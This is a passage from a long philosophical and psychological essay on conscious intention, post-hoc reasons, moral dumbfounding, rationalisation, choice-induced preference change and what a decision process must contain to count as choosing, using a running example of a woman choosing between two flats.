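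Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner obtained a similar effect in 2005 without an accomplice. A participant and a computer each moved a square rapidly around a track. When the participant pressed a key to stop the squares, one position lit up, and it seemed that either square could have stopped there. The computer always determined this position. People felt more strongly that they had caused the result if the position had flashed briefly beforehand. Because the study tested the same idea with a new task, it supports the theory more than it confirms the specific figures from 1999.

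Both experiments made it hard to know who had done what. The participants in the *I Spy* task did help to move the board, and their average ratings stayed around the middle of the scale, which suggests that many were unsure. The results show that a well-timed thought can increase a person's sense of having acted when the real cause is unclear. They don't show how often this happens when somebody acts alone, and a sense of having acted that is sometimes mistaken may still respond to real actions.

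### When did the intention begin?

Libet's argument also relies on people being able to report when they felt an intention to within a few hundred milliseconds. William Banks and Eve Isham tested this in 2009 by playing a beep shortly after people pressed a button. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. The beep can't have changed when they decided, because they had already pressed the button. They must have partly worked out the time of the decision from when they thought they had acted.

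Adam Bear and Paul Bloom (2016), in *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, found that people can also get the order of events wrong. Five white circles appeared on a screen, and participants silently picked one before one turned red. They then said whether they had picked the red circle, had picked a different one, or had not had time to pick. Since the computer selected the red circle at random, they should have picked it a fifth of the time. They reported roughly that rate when the circle turned red after a long delay, but nearly 30 per cent when it turned red very quickly.

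Bear and Bloom suggest that people sometimes had not finished choosing when the circle changed colour, so the change drew them to that circle, but they experienced the choice as having come first. Another possibility was that people who weren't sure had answered at random, which would also push the figure above a fifth. They therefore ran a second experiment with only two options, where random answers would give 50 per cent. After short delays, people still claimed more matches than that.

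These errors are only a fraction of a second long, and they disappear when people have more time. Nobody has shown that the woman could misplace her decision by days. But Libet's gap was only about a third of a second, so errors of this size matter a lot for his argument. People in the circles experiment may still have made a choice. They may have settled on the red circle because it caught their attention, and been wrong only about when.

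One way around the problem is to interrupt people before they act and ask what they intend to do. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) gave people one minute to type as many words as they could from a category, such as animals. A tone sometimes stopped them between words, and they said whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, what it was. Because the tone prevented them from typing that word, the researchers used each person's earlier pauses to estimate when they would have started it. Across two experiments with 51 people in total, conscious intention seemed to arise more than a second before that estimated time.

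Activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before tones that interrupted an intention than before other tones. By then it had also shifted towards the side of the brain controlling the hand that would have typed the first letter. On this evidence, conscious intention develops alongside preparation over the last second or so before the action, rather than only at the end.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, also interrupted people before a voluntary action, but found that the early build-up was no stronger when people reported being aware of preparing to move. Only a change in the rhythms over the movement area, shortly before the interruption, was associated with these reports. From computer models, they concluded that people may be able to sense how far the accumulation has progressed when a task requires it, but that the start of the build-up doesn't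 mark the start of a conscious intention.

The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A typist who has just thought of "otter" can truthfully say that she was about to type it, even if her fingers are not yet ready, because she knows what she is going to do before she has settled when. A person who only has to move at some arbitrary moment has nothing comparable to be aware of. Huang and colleagues also draw on a model in which people notice a weak intention only if asked about it, but notice a stronger one unprompted. If that is right, Libet's clock method may have captured only the later, stronger intention, and his participants could have reported an intention well over 200 milliseconds before they moved if asked.

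Asking people whether they intended to move may also influence their answer. *Tuning into the brain (2025)*, an analysis of five earlier experiments, argues that people rely partly on the readiness potential when they report an intention, and that it sometimes prompts the report. A person who is asked "were you about to move?" might draw on whatever preparation is under way and conclude that she was. Interrupting people avoids the bias that comes from having already acted, but it doesn't let researchers observe the experience directly.

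### Could the feeling still make a difference?

People can feel responsible for things they did not do, and they partly reconstruct the time of a decision afterwards. Neither finding rules out that the feeling of deciding sometimes contributes to an action. The feeling can influence what happens next even if the person later misjudges when it occurred, and an occasional false feeling of control doesn't make the others false.

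Libet's original figures don't show it either. If his participants' reports were accurate, they felt the intention to move about 200 milliseconds before they moved. Something earlier in the brain may have led to the intention, but causes usually have earlier causes. If an email from the agent prompts the woman to decide, and she then signs the lease, her decision still matters even though the email came first. Libet's participants had also consciously agreed to flex their wrists at some point during the experiment, and probably wouldn't have done so otherwise.

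Libet thought that people could use those 200 milliseconds to stop a movement. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in which, after the readiness potential had started, people could still cancel a spontaneous movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. This counts against the idea that the start of the build-up commits a person to moving. It's less clear that the stopping is a conscious act free of earlier causes. In *There Is No Free Won't* (2013), Filevich, Kühn and Haggard found that brain activity before a signal predicted whether people would respond to it at once or hold back. A conscious veto therefore has a history in the brain, as one would expect of any decision. That history doesn't stop the veto from affecting what a person does, just as the email doesn't stop the woman's decision from affecting what she does.

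The later work on accumulators removes a reason for believing the feeling claim, but doesn't refute it. If the brain commits to an action only in the last tenth or so of a second, the conscious intention comes early enough to affect the action, but it might still have no effect. Shum and colleagues describe a model in which a person becomes aware of an intention when a rising signal passes one threshold, and acts when it passes a higher one. The signal alone could cause the action, while the awareness merely accompanied it, as a fuel gauge rises while someone fills the tank.

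To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to remove or change the conscious intention, leave the rest of the process unchanged, and see whether people still acted the same way. None of these experiments does that, and it may be very hard to do, because changing the experience would probably also change the brain activity that goes with it. An experiment like Libet's could time only the last moment before the woman signed. She had been thinking consciously about traffic and kitchens for days, and to find out whether those thoughts mattered, researchers would have to change them and see which flat she took.

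## If reasons are produced afterwards, what do they do?

Suppose the woman took flat A for its address, and thought of the quiet only when her friend asked why. The quiet played no part in that decision, but her answer could still persuade her friend to look for somewhere quiet himself, or change what she looks for when the lease runs out. Some of the best-known work on reasons produced afterwards is about moral judgement, where people who condemn something usually expect to be able to say why.

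### Judging first and arguing later

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asks readers to judge a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception and enjoy the experience, which makes them feel closer, but they decide not to do it again and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, although the story seems to exclude both. Many finally say they can't explain why it's wrong but know that it is.

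Haidt thinks most moral judgements come from intuition, meaning that a sense of good or bad appears in consciousness without any awareness of the steps that led to it. Conscious reasoning follows, usually because someone has asked for a justification. The person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge trying to find the truth.

In Haidt's model, reasoning still influences moral judgement, but mainly through other people. If one person explains to another why Julie and Mark were wrong, the explanation may produce a new intuition in the listener. People may also adopt a friend's judgement without hearing any reasons. Haidt thinks people can, but rarely do, change their own minds in private by reasoning against a weak intuition or by imagining themselves in someone else's position.

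His case partly depends on reading correlations in the opposite direction from earlier psychologists. For example, people who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion. The correlation alone can't show whether the belief leads them to oppose it, or whether they feel that abortion is wrong and adopt the belief to support that feeling.

Fine's *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* replies that an intuition may come from earlier reasoning that has become automatic. Someone who once thought hard about eating meat might now feel immediate disgust at a steak. She gives her reasons after judging the steak, but she may have worked them out years earlier.

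### How many people have no reason?

Haidt and his colleagues called it moral dumbfounding when people maintained a judgement without being able to support it. In *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), an interviewer questioned 31 students and argued against whatever reasons they gave. The share who said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end, so about two thirds still condemned it.

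Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that many of these students had good reasons and had stopped mentioning them. They first asked 24 students how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but doubted that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that no one close to them would suffer bad consequences (20).

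The second study imitated the original interview. Of 28 students, 21 condemned the siblings. An interviewer told nearly all of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 agreed with the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons about harm. Most said they had felt pressed to withdraw them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be hurt.

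In their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason for their judgement. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and found 14 who believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Only four of the 14 had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four changed her judgement, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one of the 53 students dumbfounded in the original sense.

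This shows that Haidt's interviewers probably overlooked reasons that people had, but not that those reasons produced the judgements. A student may expect Julie and Mark to suffer because he already feels that they did wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that he would still have a reason to condemn them. That is true, but by Davidson's distinction, he could have that reason without condemning them because of it.

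McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) make the same objection in *Reasons or rationalizations*. They argue that ticking a box next to a reason is poor evidence that someone's judgement rests on it, and that people should also mention the reason unprompted and apply it consistently in other cases. With these stricter tests, they again found people who condemned the siblings without a reason. In two of the studies in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20 and 16 per cent of participants were dumbfounded, or 32 and 24 per cent counting those who only declared that the act was wrong. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later found the effect outside Western countries in *Just wrong?*.

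Estimates of dumbfounding range from about 2 to about 68 per cent, depending mostly on what researchers accept as a reason. A student who says "It's just wrong" may be admitting that they have no reason, or may mean that incest breaks a rule that holds whether or not anyone gets hurt. In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, students who gave such answers tended to believe in rules of that kind. Dumbfounding seems to be real but much less common than Haidt's interviews suggested. Even a dumbfounded student evaluates what the siblings did, since an instant feeling that something is bad is an evaluation.

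### Arguments for a wary listener

Haidt compares reasoning to a lawyer's work, and Mercier and Sperber, the main source of the social claim, explain why people would have evolved to do it. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they proposed that reasoning is for producing arguments and evaluating other people's. Humans learn a great deal from one another, but a speaker may be mistaken or lying, so listeners have to be careful about whom they believe. If the speaker gives an argument, a listener who doesn't trust her can check the argument instead. In their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they gave equal weight to justification. By giving a reason for what she did, a person protects her reputation and tells others what they can expect of her.

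If this is right, we would expect people to be lenient with their own arguments and strict with other people's. A speaker saves effort by offering the first argument that comes to mind, because the listener will object if it's bad. A listener who was equally lenient would end up believing many false claims.

In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this with a version of the choice blindness trick. Participants solved logic problems and wrote down an argument for each answer. They then evaluated answers and arguments presented as someone else's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. Some of them may just have been defending the different answer the experimenters had attributed to them. But they rejected their own bad arguments more often than their good ones, so they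 were also checking the logic more carefully than when they wrote the arguments.

The theory also predicts that groups reason better than individuals, because members have a motive to find fault with each other's arguments. A standard test is Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4, or only E. The correct answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

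David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9 per cent of students working alone got this right, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. Many groups must have found the answer by discussing it, because too few would have included someone who could solve the task alone. If 9 per cent of people can solve it, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 per cent, and for a group of six it is about 43 per cent.

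The selection task has a correct answer that anyone can verify once they hear the argument for it. Two people arguing about incest or flats have no such answer to check, and Haidt considers persuasion rare in moral disputes. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reply that people consistently underestimate how well exchanging arguments works. Both may be right if exchanging arguments works better on questions whose answers can be verified.

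Reasons can still affect the speaker's own decisions. Mercier and Sperber argue that people often choose whatever is easiest to justify. They cite a 1992 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students whether they would buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii after a difficult exam. The holiday would be bought by 54 per cent of those told to imagine that they had passed and 57 per cent of those told to imagine that they had failed. But when students had to imagine not knowing the result yet, only 32 per cent would buy it, and 61 per cent would pay five dollars to postpone the decision until they knew. Although the holiday was attractive either way, these students lacked a reason to buy it because they couldn't yet say whether they would be celebrating or recovering.

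Reasons can exist for other people, as the social claim says, and still affect a choice, as when a woman looks for a flat that she can defend to her friend. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks that people also came to use it to reflect and make important decisions, so its origin doesn't tell us what it does now.

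### What a made-up reason could teach

Wanting to persuade others explains why people would tell a flattering story, but it doesn't as easily explain why they come to believe it. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) proposes that believing the story can be useful even when there is nobody to impress.

In ordinary planning, a person's beliefs and desires lead to an action. In rationalisation, the person acts first, then works out what beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and adopts them. The result is a fiction if the action came from habit, instinct or conformity to a norm, because no such beliefs or desires produced it.

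Cushman argues that an invented reason can still be useful because people's instincts, habits and norms contain information they may never have put into words. They contain it because natural selection shaped the instincts, reward shaped the habits, and cultural evolution shaped the norms. In his example, a woman recoils from a snake without knowing that many snakes are venomous. If she then decides that she recoiled because she believed snakes are dangerous, she is wrong about the cause, but the belief is true and she can now use it in planning. She might keep her children out of the long grass, for instance, which the instinct alone would not have led her to do.

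Plenty of other beliefs would also explain her reaction. She might conclude that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman therefore compares rationalisation to Bayesian inference, which weighs how well a belief would explain the action against how plausible the belief was beforehand:

P(belief | action) = P(action | belief) × P(belief) ÷ P(action)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that snakes were dangerous. A planner who believed they were dangerous would recoil 90 per cent of the time, and one who believed they were harmless would recoil 10 per cent of the time. The two explanations then have weights of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the chance that snakes are dangerous rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69 per cent. The crossbow theory explains the recoil equally well, but its probability was near zero to begin with and remains near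 zero.

It is harder to see what people learn by explaining their habits, because the experiences that train a habit should also have taught them the corresponding facts. Cushman answers that people forget the facts, or never noticed them, but keep the habit. Explaining a habit can also teach them what to aim for. A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving may explain that she wanted to catch her opponent off balance. If she adopts this as a goal, she can plan for it in situations that the habit doesn't cover.

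The inference is only as reliable as the instinct or habit it starts from. Suppose a man crosses the road to avoid a stranger because he has absorbed a prejudice. If he then concludes that the stranger must have been dangerous, rationalising has turned a bad habit into a false belief, which he can apply more widely. Cushman accepts that rationalising sometimes goes wrong, and claims only that it is useful on average.

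Altay and Mercier (2020) object that the available data don't show this. To support the theory, researchers would need evidence that people reason or decide better after rationalising, and they find none. They think people rationalise to manage their reputations. A commentary co-written by Thomas and Sarnecka adds that rationalising can be useful by making beliefs less accurate, and suggests that its main benefit is to make people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, doubts that there is as much rationalisation to explain as Cushman supposes.

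The objection about evidence is the most damaging, since the examples of the snake and the tennis player show only how rationalisation could help. One experiment even suggests the opposite. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous picture. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked the posters, 36 per cent took a humorous one, compared with 5 per cent of the others. A few weeks later, those who had given reasons were less happy with their posters than the others. This isn't a direct test of Cushman's theory, because the students were explaining their tastes rather than a past action. But the reasons they came up with apparently changed their choices for the worse.

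Altay and Mercier don't deny that rationalisations affect behaviour. They say that this happens because other people hold us to them.

### Living up to a stated reason

Three philosophers have made that thought central to their accounts of the mind. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman argued that people have a standing desire to understand what they are doing, and that the easiest way to satisfy it is to do what they already expect to do. If the woman has told her friend that she can't bear noise, taking a room above a pub would leave her puzzled about herself, so she has a motive not to take it.

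Velleman later applied this to Dennett's view of the self as a character in a story. Dennett had imagined a robot that writes a novel which turns out to match its own life. Velleman pointed out that such a robot could keep its story true either by writing down what it had done or by doing what it had written, in which case the story would help determine what the robot did.

Victoria McGeer thinks much of the pressure to live up to what we say about ourselves comes from other people. She argued in a 2007 paper, "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology", that talk of beliefs and desires regulates how people behave, as well as describing and predicting it. Someone who says she values quiet leads others to expect her to act accordingly. If she then rents above a pub, a friend will ask why, and she will have to explain, change her behaviour or take back what she said. On this account, people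 know their own minds partly because it's up to them to act as they have said, as it is when they make a promise.

Tadeusz Zawidzki puts the idea in an evolutionary context in *Mindshaping* (2013). Working out what other people think and want is very difficult if they could think or want anything. It becomes much easier if people first make one another more alike and more predictable. Zawidzki thinks they do this by imitating and teaching one another, enforcing norms, and trying to live up to the stories they tell about themselves.

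All three accounts can accept the findings on confabulation. The woman's statement about how she came to rent flat A may be false, and nothing she does later can change that, but the statement affects what she does next.

There is some evidence that people act to fit what they have said. In a 1980 study by Steven Sherman, a caller asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. Almost half said yes. When another caller made the request a few days later, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. Most of the people who said yes were probably overestimating their willingness to help, but making the prediction led some of them to agree. The effect isn't dependable, however. An early experiment found that asking students whether they would vote raised turnout, but a much larger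 replication in 2003 found no effect.

Sherman's participants were also predicting what they would do, not explaining why they had done something, and someone can stick to a prediction merely to avoid embarrassment. To test whether giving a reason has this effect, researchers need to look at what people choose after explaining an earlier choice, or at least after making one.

### Do people come to prefer what they chose?

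The usual experiment goes back to Jack Brehm, who in 1956 asked women to rate household items such as a toaster and a radio. He let each woman keep one of two items she had rated, then asked for new ratings. The women rated the item they had chosen higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists took this as evidence that choosing had changed what the women liked. They have since repeated the experiment many times with people and, more recently, with the language model GPT-4o.

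In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the design can produce this result even when nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a hundred women all rate the toaster and the radio at 6. Half of them actually like the toaster at 7 and the radio at 5, and the other half the reverse, but their first ratings missed the difference. Each woman takes the item she really prefers. If the second ratings are more accurate, the chosen items will average 7 and the rejected ones 5. The two-point gap would look like an effect of choosing, but the women already had these preferences before they chose.

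One way to check is to have some people rate the items twice before they choose. Their choice can't have affected either rating, so any shift in favour of the item they later choose must come from the artefact. Researchers can then see whether the shift is larger when people choose after the first rating and before the second.

Another way to rule out the artefact is to use a choice that can't reveal an existing preference. Cushman describes a 2010 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who tricked people into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People came to like the destination they thought they had picked more than they had before. No real preference had guided the "choice", so the artefact can't explain the change. The card trick, which also changes what people choose later, has a similar advantage. Johansson (2013)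 reports that people came to find the faces they had originally rejected more attractive, even when they rated each face on its own.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's proof is incorrect as stated, but the example of the toaster and the radio still shows how Brehm's design can mislead. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled the experiments that avoid the artefact and concluded that choices do change preferences. Some older results remain doubtful, including two that Cushman relies on. One came from monkeys and the other from people who couldn't remember what they had chosen, and both studies used designs open to Chen and Risen's objection.

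These experiments partly support the self-regulation accounts. They show that a choice, or even the belief that one has chosen, can affect later preferences, but they don't show that a reason caused the change. The women in Brehm's experiment didn't have to explain their choices, and they may have liked the toaster more simply because it was now theirs. The result fits nearly every theory in this area. Bem would say that the women inferred what they liked from what they took, and Cushman would say that they extracted a useful desire from the choice.

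The political survey by Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of giving reasons, because opinions shifted further among the people who had to argue for their altered answers. Arguing may have made them think about the view longer or remember it better. Even so, they produced the arguments after the answers they were defending, and the arguments apparently influenced what they said later.

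### From one decision to the next

A reason counts as produced afterwards only in relation to a particular decision, so it can still shape later ones. When her lease on flat A ends, the woman may begin by ruling out every flat on a main road, because she remembers moving to flat A for the quiet. If she then compares the remaining flats by how quiet they are and takes the quietest, quiet is her operative reason for choosing it. She can give a friend the same answer she gave about flat A, and it will be true this time, although quiet had nothing to do with her choosing flat A.

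The same thing can happen within what looks like a single decision. Renting a flat takes several steps, such as choosing which ones to view, going back for a second look and signing. Suppose she asks for a second viewing of A because of its address, but tells her friend that evening that she asked because it was quiet. At the second viewing she listens for traffic, hears none, and signs. She came up with the reason after asking for the viewing but before signing, so it could still affect whether she signed.

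A defender of the narrative view could correctly reply that all this concerns the second decision, and that her reason for the first was still only a story. That is enough to support the report claim. But the narrative view also says that reasons play no part in making decisions, and showing that each reason follows some decision doesn't establish this. Its defenders would also have to show that the reason doesn't influence any later decision, and the students who took the humorous posters are evidence that it can.

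The influence may not be good for her. If the woman cares about the address but has convinced herself that she cares about the quiet, she may move to a quiet street in the wrong part of town and wonder why she likes it less than she expected.

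## What must a decision process contain to count as choosing?

The functional view makes choosing depend on the process behind a decision, but it leaves open how much that process has to contain. Decision theory is the mathematical study of how agents select between options, but its basic tools don't provide a minimum, because they describe decisions in the broad sense and don't separate choices from other decisions.

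### What decision theory asks for

The simplest tool is a choice function, a rule that takes a set of available options and returns one of them. In symbols, *C* is a choice function if, for every set *S* that contains at least one option,

*C*(*S*) ∈ *S*

where ∈ means "is a member of". If the woman takes A when she can have A or B, then *C*({A, B}) = A. Decision theorists usually add some consistency conditions. One of them, contraction consistency, says that losing an option she didn't want should make no difference. If she would take A from a list of A, B and the flat above the nightclub, she should still take A once the nightclub flat has gone. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, explain that when someone's decisions meet all the standard conditions, exactly one preference ordering fits them, and the person always takes the highest-ranked option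 available.

A person can have a consistent choice function without evaluating the options. Someone who always takes the flat that comes first alphabetically has one, and an economist who saw only her leases could describe her as preferring flat A to flat B.

The second tool deals with uncertainty. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the agent's point of view, and the expected utility of an act *a* is

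EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

The sum covers every state *s* the world might be in. *P*(*s*) is how likely the agent thinks that state is, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* if the world is in that state. According to the rule in *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making*, an agent prefers one decision to another if and only if the first has the greater expected value.

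Suppose a pub might open beneath flat A. A is worth 6.8 to the woman without the pub and 2 with it, while B is worth 4.8 either way. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a pub, the expected utility of A is 0.8 × 6.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.84, and she should take A. If she thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the expected utility of A is only 4.4, and she should take B.

Neither tool represents experience or reasons. The formula gives the same result for a woman who agonises over the pub and for one who feels nothing. The figure of 6.8 doesn't show whether she values A for its quiet or its address, so it can't show which reason she acted on.

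### Two flats and a card

We can find out what else a choice needs by looking at where figures like 6.8 and 4.8 might come from. Suppose the woman scores each flat out of ten for quiet and size, and weights quiet at 0.7 and size at 0.3. The total for A is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. The last column shows the totals if she reverses the weights.

| | Quiet | Size | Total if quiet matters more | Total if size matters more |
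|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Flat B | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

If she instead followed a card in her pocket with "A" written on it, she would be using a lookup table with a single entry. The card would give the same answer as the comparison, and the lease would look the same.

The comparison and the card can give different answers when something changes. If she starts working from home and needs more space, the weights might reverse, and then B wins by 7.2 to 5.2. If the landlord of B fits better windows and its score for quiet rises from 3 to 9, B wins by 9 to 6.8 even with the original weights. In both cases the card still reads "A". The comparison therefore meets the definition of choice, since she settles on A because of how she evaluates the flats and would have settled on B if she had evaluated them differently.

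A bigger table could imitate this. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and weights go up in tenths, there are 11⁵, or 161,051, possible cases, and a programmer could store the right answer for each. Like McCarthy's stored moves for noughts and crosses, this table would give the right answers without comparing anything, but it would fail if a third flat were added or a flat scored 8.5.

To choose between the flats, the woman needs some representation of both, some way of ranking them, and a link from the ranking to what she does. She doesn't have to do any arithmetic. Many people in the studies by Morris and colleagues went by a single attribute, and someone who takes the quieter flat without considering anything else has still compared the two.

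### Are the weights in her head or in the theory?

Some economists would say that this requires too much. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics", in which a theory of choice predicts only what people will choose. On this behaviourist reading, a weight of 0.7 on quiet is a convenient summary of which flats the woman takes. If the big table would give the same flats, the same theory is true of it, and there is no further question about which of them really compared anything.

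Dietrich and List defend the opposite reading, mentalism, on which preferences and beliefs are real states that help produce behaviour. They argue that the best theories of economic decisions include something that plays the role of a preference, so economists should accept that preferences exist unless they have grounds to doubt those theories. Other scientists already treat the things their best theories refer to in this way. Physicists, for example, accepted electrons although nobody can see one directly.

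The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. This violates contraction consistency, so no ranking of the apples explains his choices, but they make sense if he is too polite to take the biggest apple available. He could also be following a rule about always leaving something better for others, or trying to win his host's approval. All three explanations may fit every choice he makes at dinner and still differ about what is going on in his mind. They also predict different choices if he were alone, and different answers if someone asked him why and he replied honestly.

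*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a difficulty for this position by arguing that if a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, then claims about mental states amount to claims about which inputs lead to which outputs, and the behaviourist can accept those. This is a good objection if we describe the role only from outside. But the woman also goes through an intermediate step that the big table lacks. She works out a total for B on the way to taking A, and interfering with that step alone would change her answer.

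Mentalism doesn't require the number 0.7 to be written anywhere in her brain. The scale is chosen for convenience, since multiplying all her utilities by ten would leave every decision the same. It also doesn't require her to feel anything. Dietrich and List deliberately leave aside what it is like to have a preference and consider only what preferences do.

Dennett's intentional stance falls between the two readings. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act on that. The woman's friend does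 this when he predicts that she will turn down a room above a pub. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024), Dennett held that anything we can predict usefully and in great detail in this way is by definition an intentional system.

The card doesn't qualify, since "it says A" predicts everything it will ever do. The big table is a harder case, because we could predict its answers very well by supposing that it wants a quiet flat. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a similar objection to behavioural tests of intelligence by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. Dennett replied that nobody could build such a machine, because it would need an astronomical number of entries, so anything that passes a demanding test in practice must be doing something cleverer. That is a fair reply about conversations, but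 it doesn't apply to the choice between two flats, because the table's 161,051 entries would fit easily on a phone.

List proposes a way to keep Dennett's test without this result. He treats the success of the intentional stance as an indicator that a system is an agent, much as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but is not itself the ability to drive. On this view, the friend's successful predictions are evidence that the woman compares flats, but examining what happens inside her could still show that she doesn't.

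### Machines that choose

If choosing consists of representing options, ranking them and acting on the ranking, a deterministic machine could choose. The computer scientist Gary Drescher defended this conclusion in *Good and Real* (2006) and in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*.

Drescher asks his audience to imagine a virtual world inside a computer. The program fixes how the world starts and how to calculate everything that follows, so nothing in it could turn out otherwise. A simulated agent stands with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it went right and would fall if it went left. Because it values the fruit and not the fall, it goes right. Drescher holds that choosing, in people as well as in the machine, is this process of selecting an action by how desirable its results would be.

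Drescher answers the objection that the agent was always going to go right by saying that the same is true of any calculation. When a computer adds a list of numbers, the total is fixed before it starts, but it is still adding. Likewise, the scores and weights in the table fix the result for flat A at 6.8, but the woman still has to work it out.

In Drescher's world, the agent's comparison of its options is part of how the outcome comes about, even though the outcome is settled. The agent never goes left, because it considered going left and saw the cliff. An agent that saw no point in comparing because the outcome was settled, as a fatalist might, would do worse. An agent with a card that said "right" would also get the fruit, but only until somebody swapped the fruit and the cliff.

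All this requires the machine to work out what would happen if it did something it won't do. Drescher admits that he has no precise theory of this "would be" relation. He defines a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if the laws of physics, applied to its state then, imply that his right hand is up now. In a deterministic universe, if he were to raise his hand, the universe would have had that property. He draws the surprising conclusion that he has a choice about the distant past, although he can't change or cause it. Many people will take this as a sign that he has the wrong relation. They can still accept his account of the agent and the cliff, where going left would cause the fall.

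### Why the options have to look open

A deliberating person also has to work out the results of something she won't do, which means she must treat it as something she might do. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), the philosopher Isaac Levi says that someone choosing between options should regard each as a serious possibility. If the woman were already certain she wouldn't take B, she would have nothing left to decide.

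Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, who had discussed the issue in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), also hold the stronger view that she shouldn't give her own present options any probability at all, even one as modest as the 70 per cent in Liu and Price's example. They think such a probability would be useless to her. The formula for expected utility uses probabilities for states of the world, such as the opening of a pub, and has no place for a probability that she will take A. Levi says that neither of them thinks it impossible or necessarily incoherent for her to assign one, though people sometimes report their view as the claim that she can't.

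Levi also has an argument about betting. Suppose the woman prefers A, and her friend offers her a bet that pays £10 if she takes A. She can buy the bet and then take A, which earns her a profit at any price below £10, so the bet's fair price is £10. If fair prices measure how strongly people believe things, she must be certain that she will take A. But then B is no longer a serious possibility for her, and by Levi's first principle it is no longer one of her options. The same would happen whenever she preferred one option to another, so her options would always shrink to the ones that are rational to choose, and a theory of rational choice would never rule anything out.

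The main objection, which Wlodek Rabinowicz made in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), is that the woman's willingness to buy the bet together with flat A doesn't show what she would pay for the bet by itself. If she has any doubt about whether she will take A, she may well refuse to pay £10 for a bet that can at best return her £10. Levi answers that there is no room for such doubt if taking A is up to her, and that someone who considers the bet by itself has stopped deliberating.

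This answer suits an ideal agent better than an ordinary person. The woman might know that she has preferred the quieter flat every time she has moved, tell her mother that she will probably take A, and then keep comparing the two. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the whole thesis and suggests many uses for probabilities about one's own choices in theories of decision.

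Whoever is right about that, a forecast can't replace the comparison. If the woman reasoned "I'll probably take A, so I'll take A", she would be using her forecast like the card in her pocket. This explains why the options look open to anyone choosing, whatever the laws of physics are. Her friend may be quite sure that she will take A, and he isn't making a mistake, but his certainty doesn't help her compare the flats.

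### Alternatives at the level of agents

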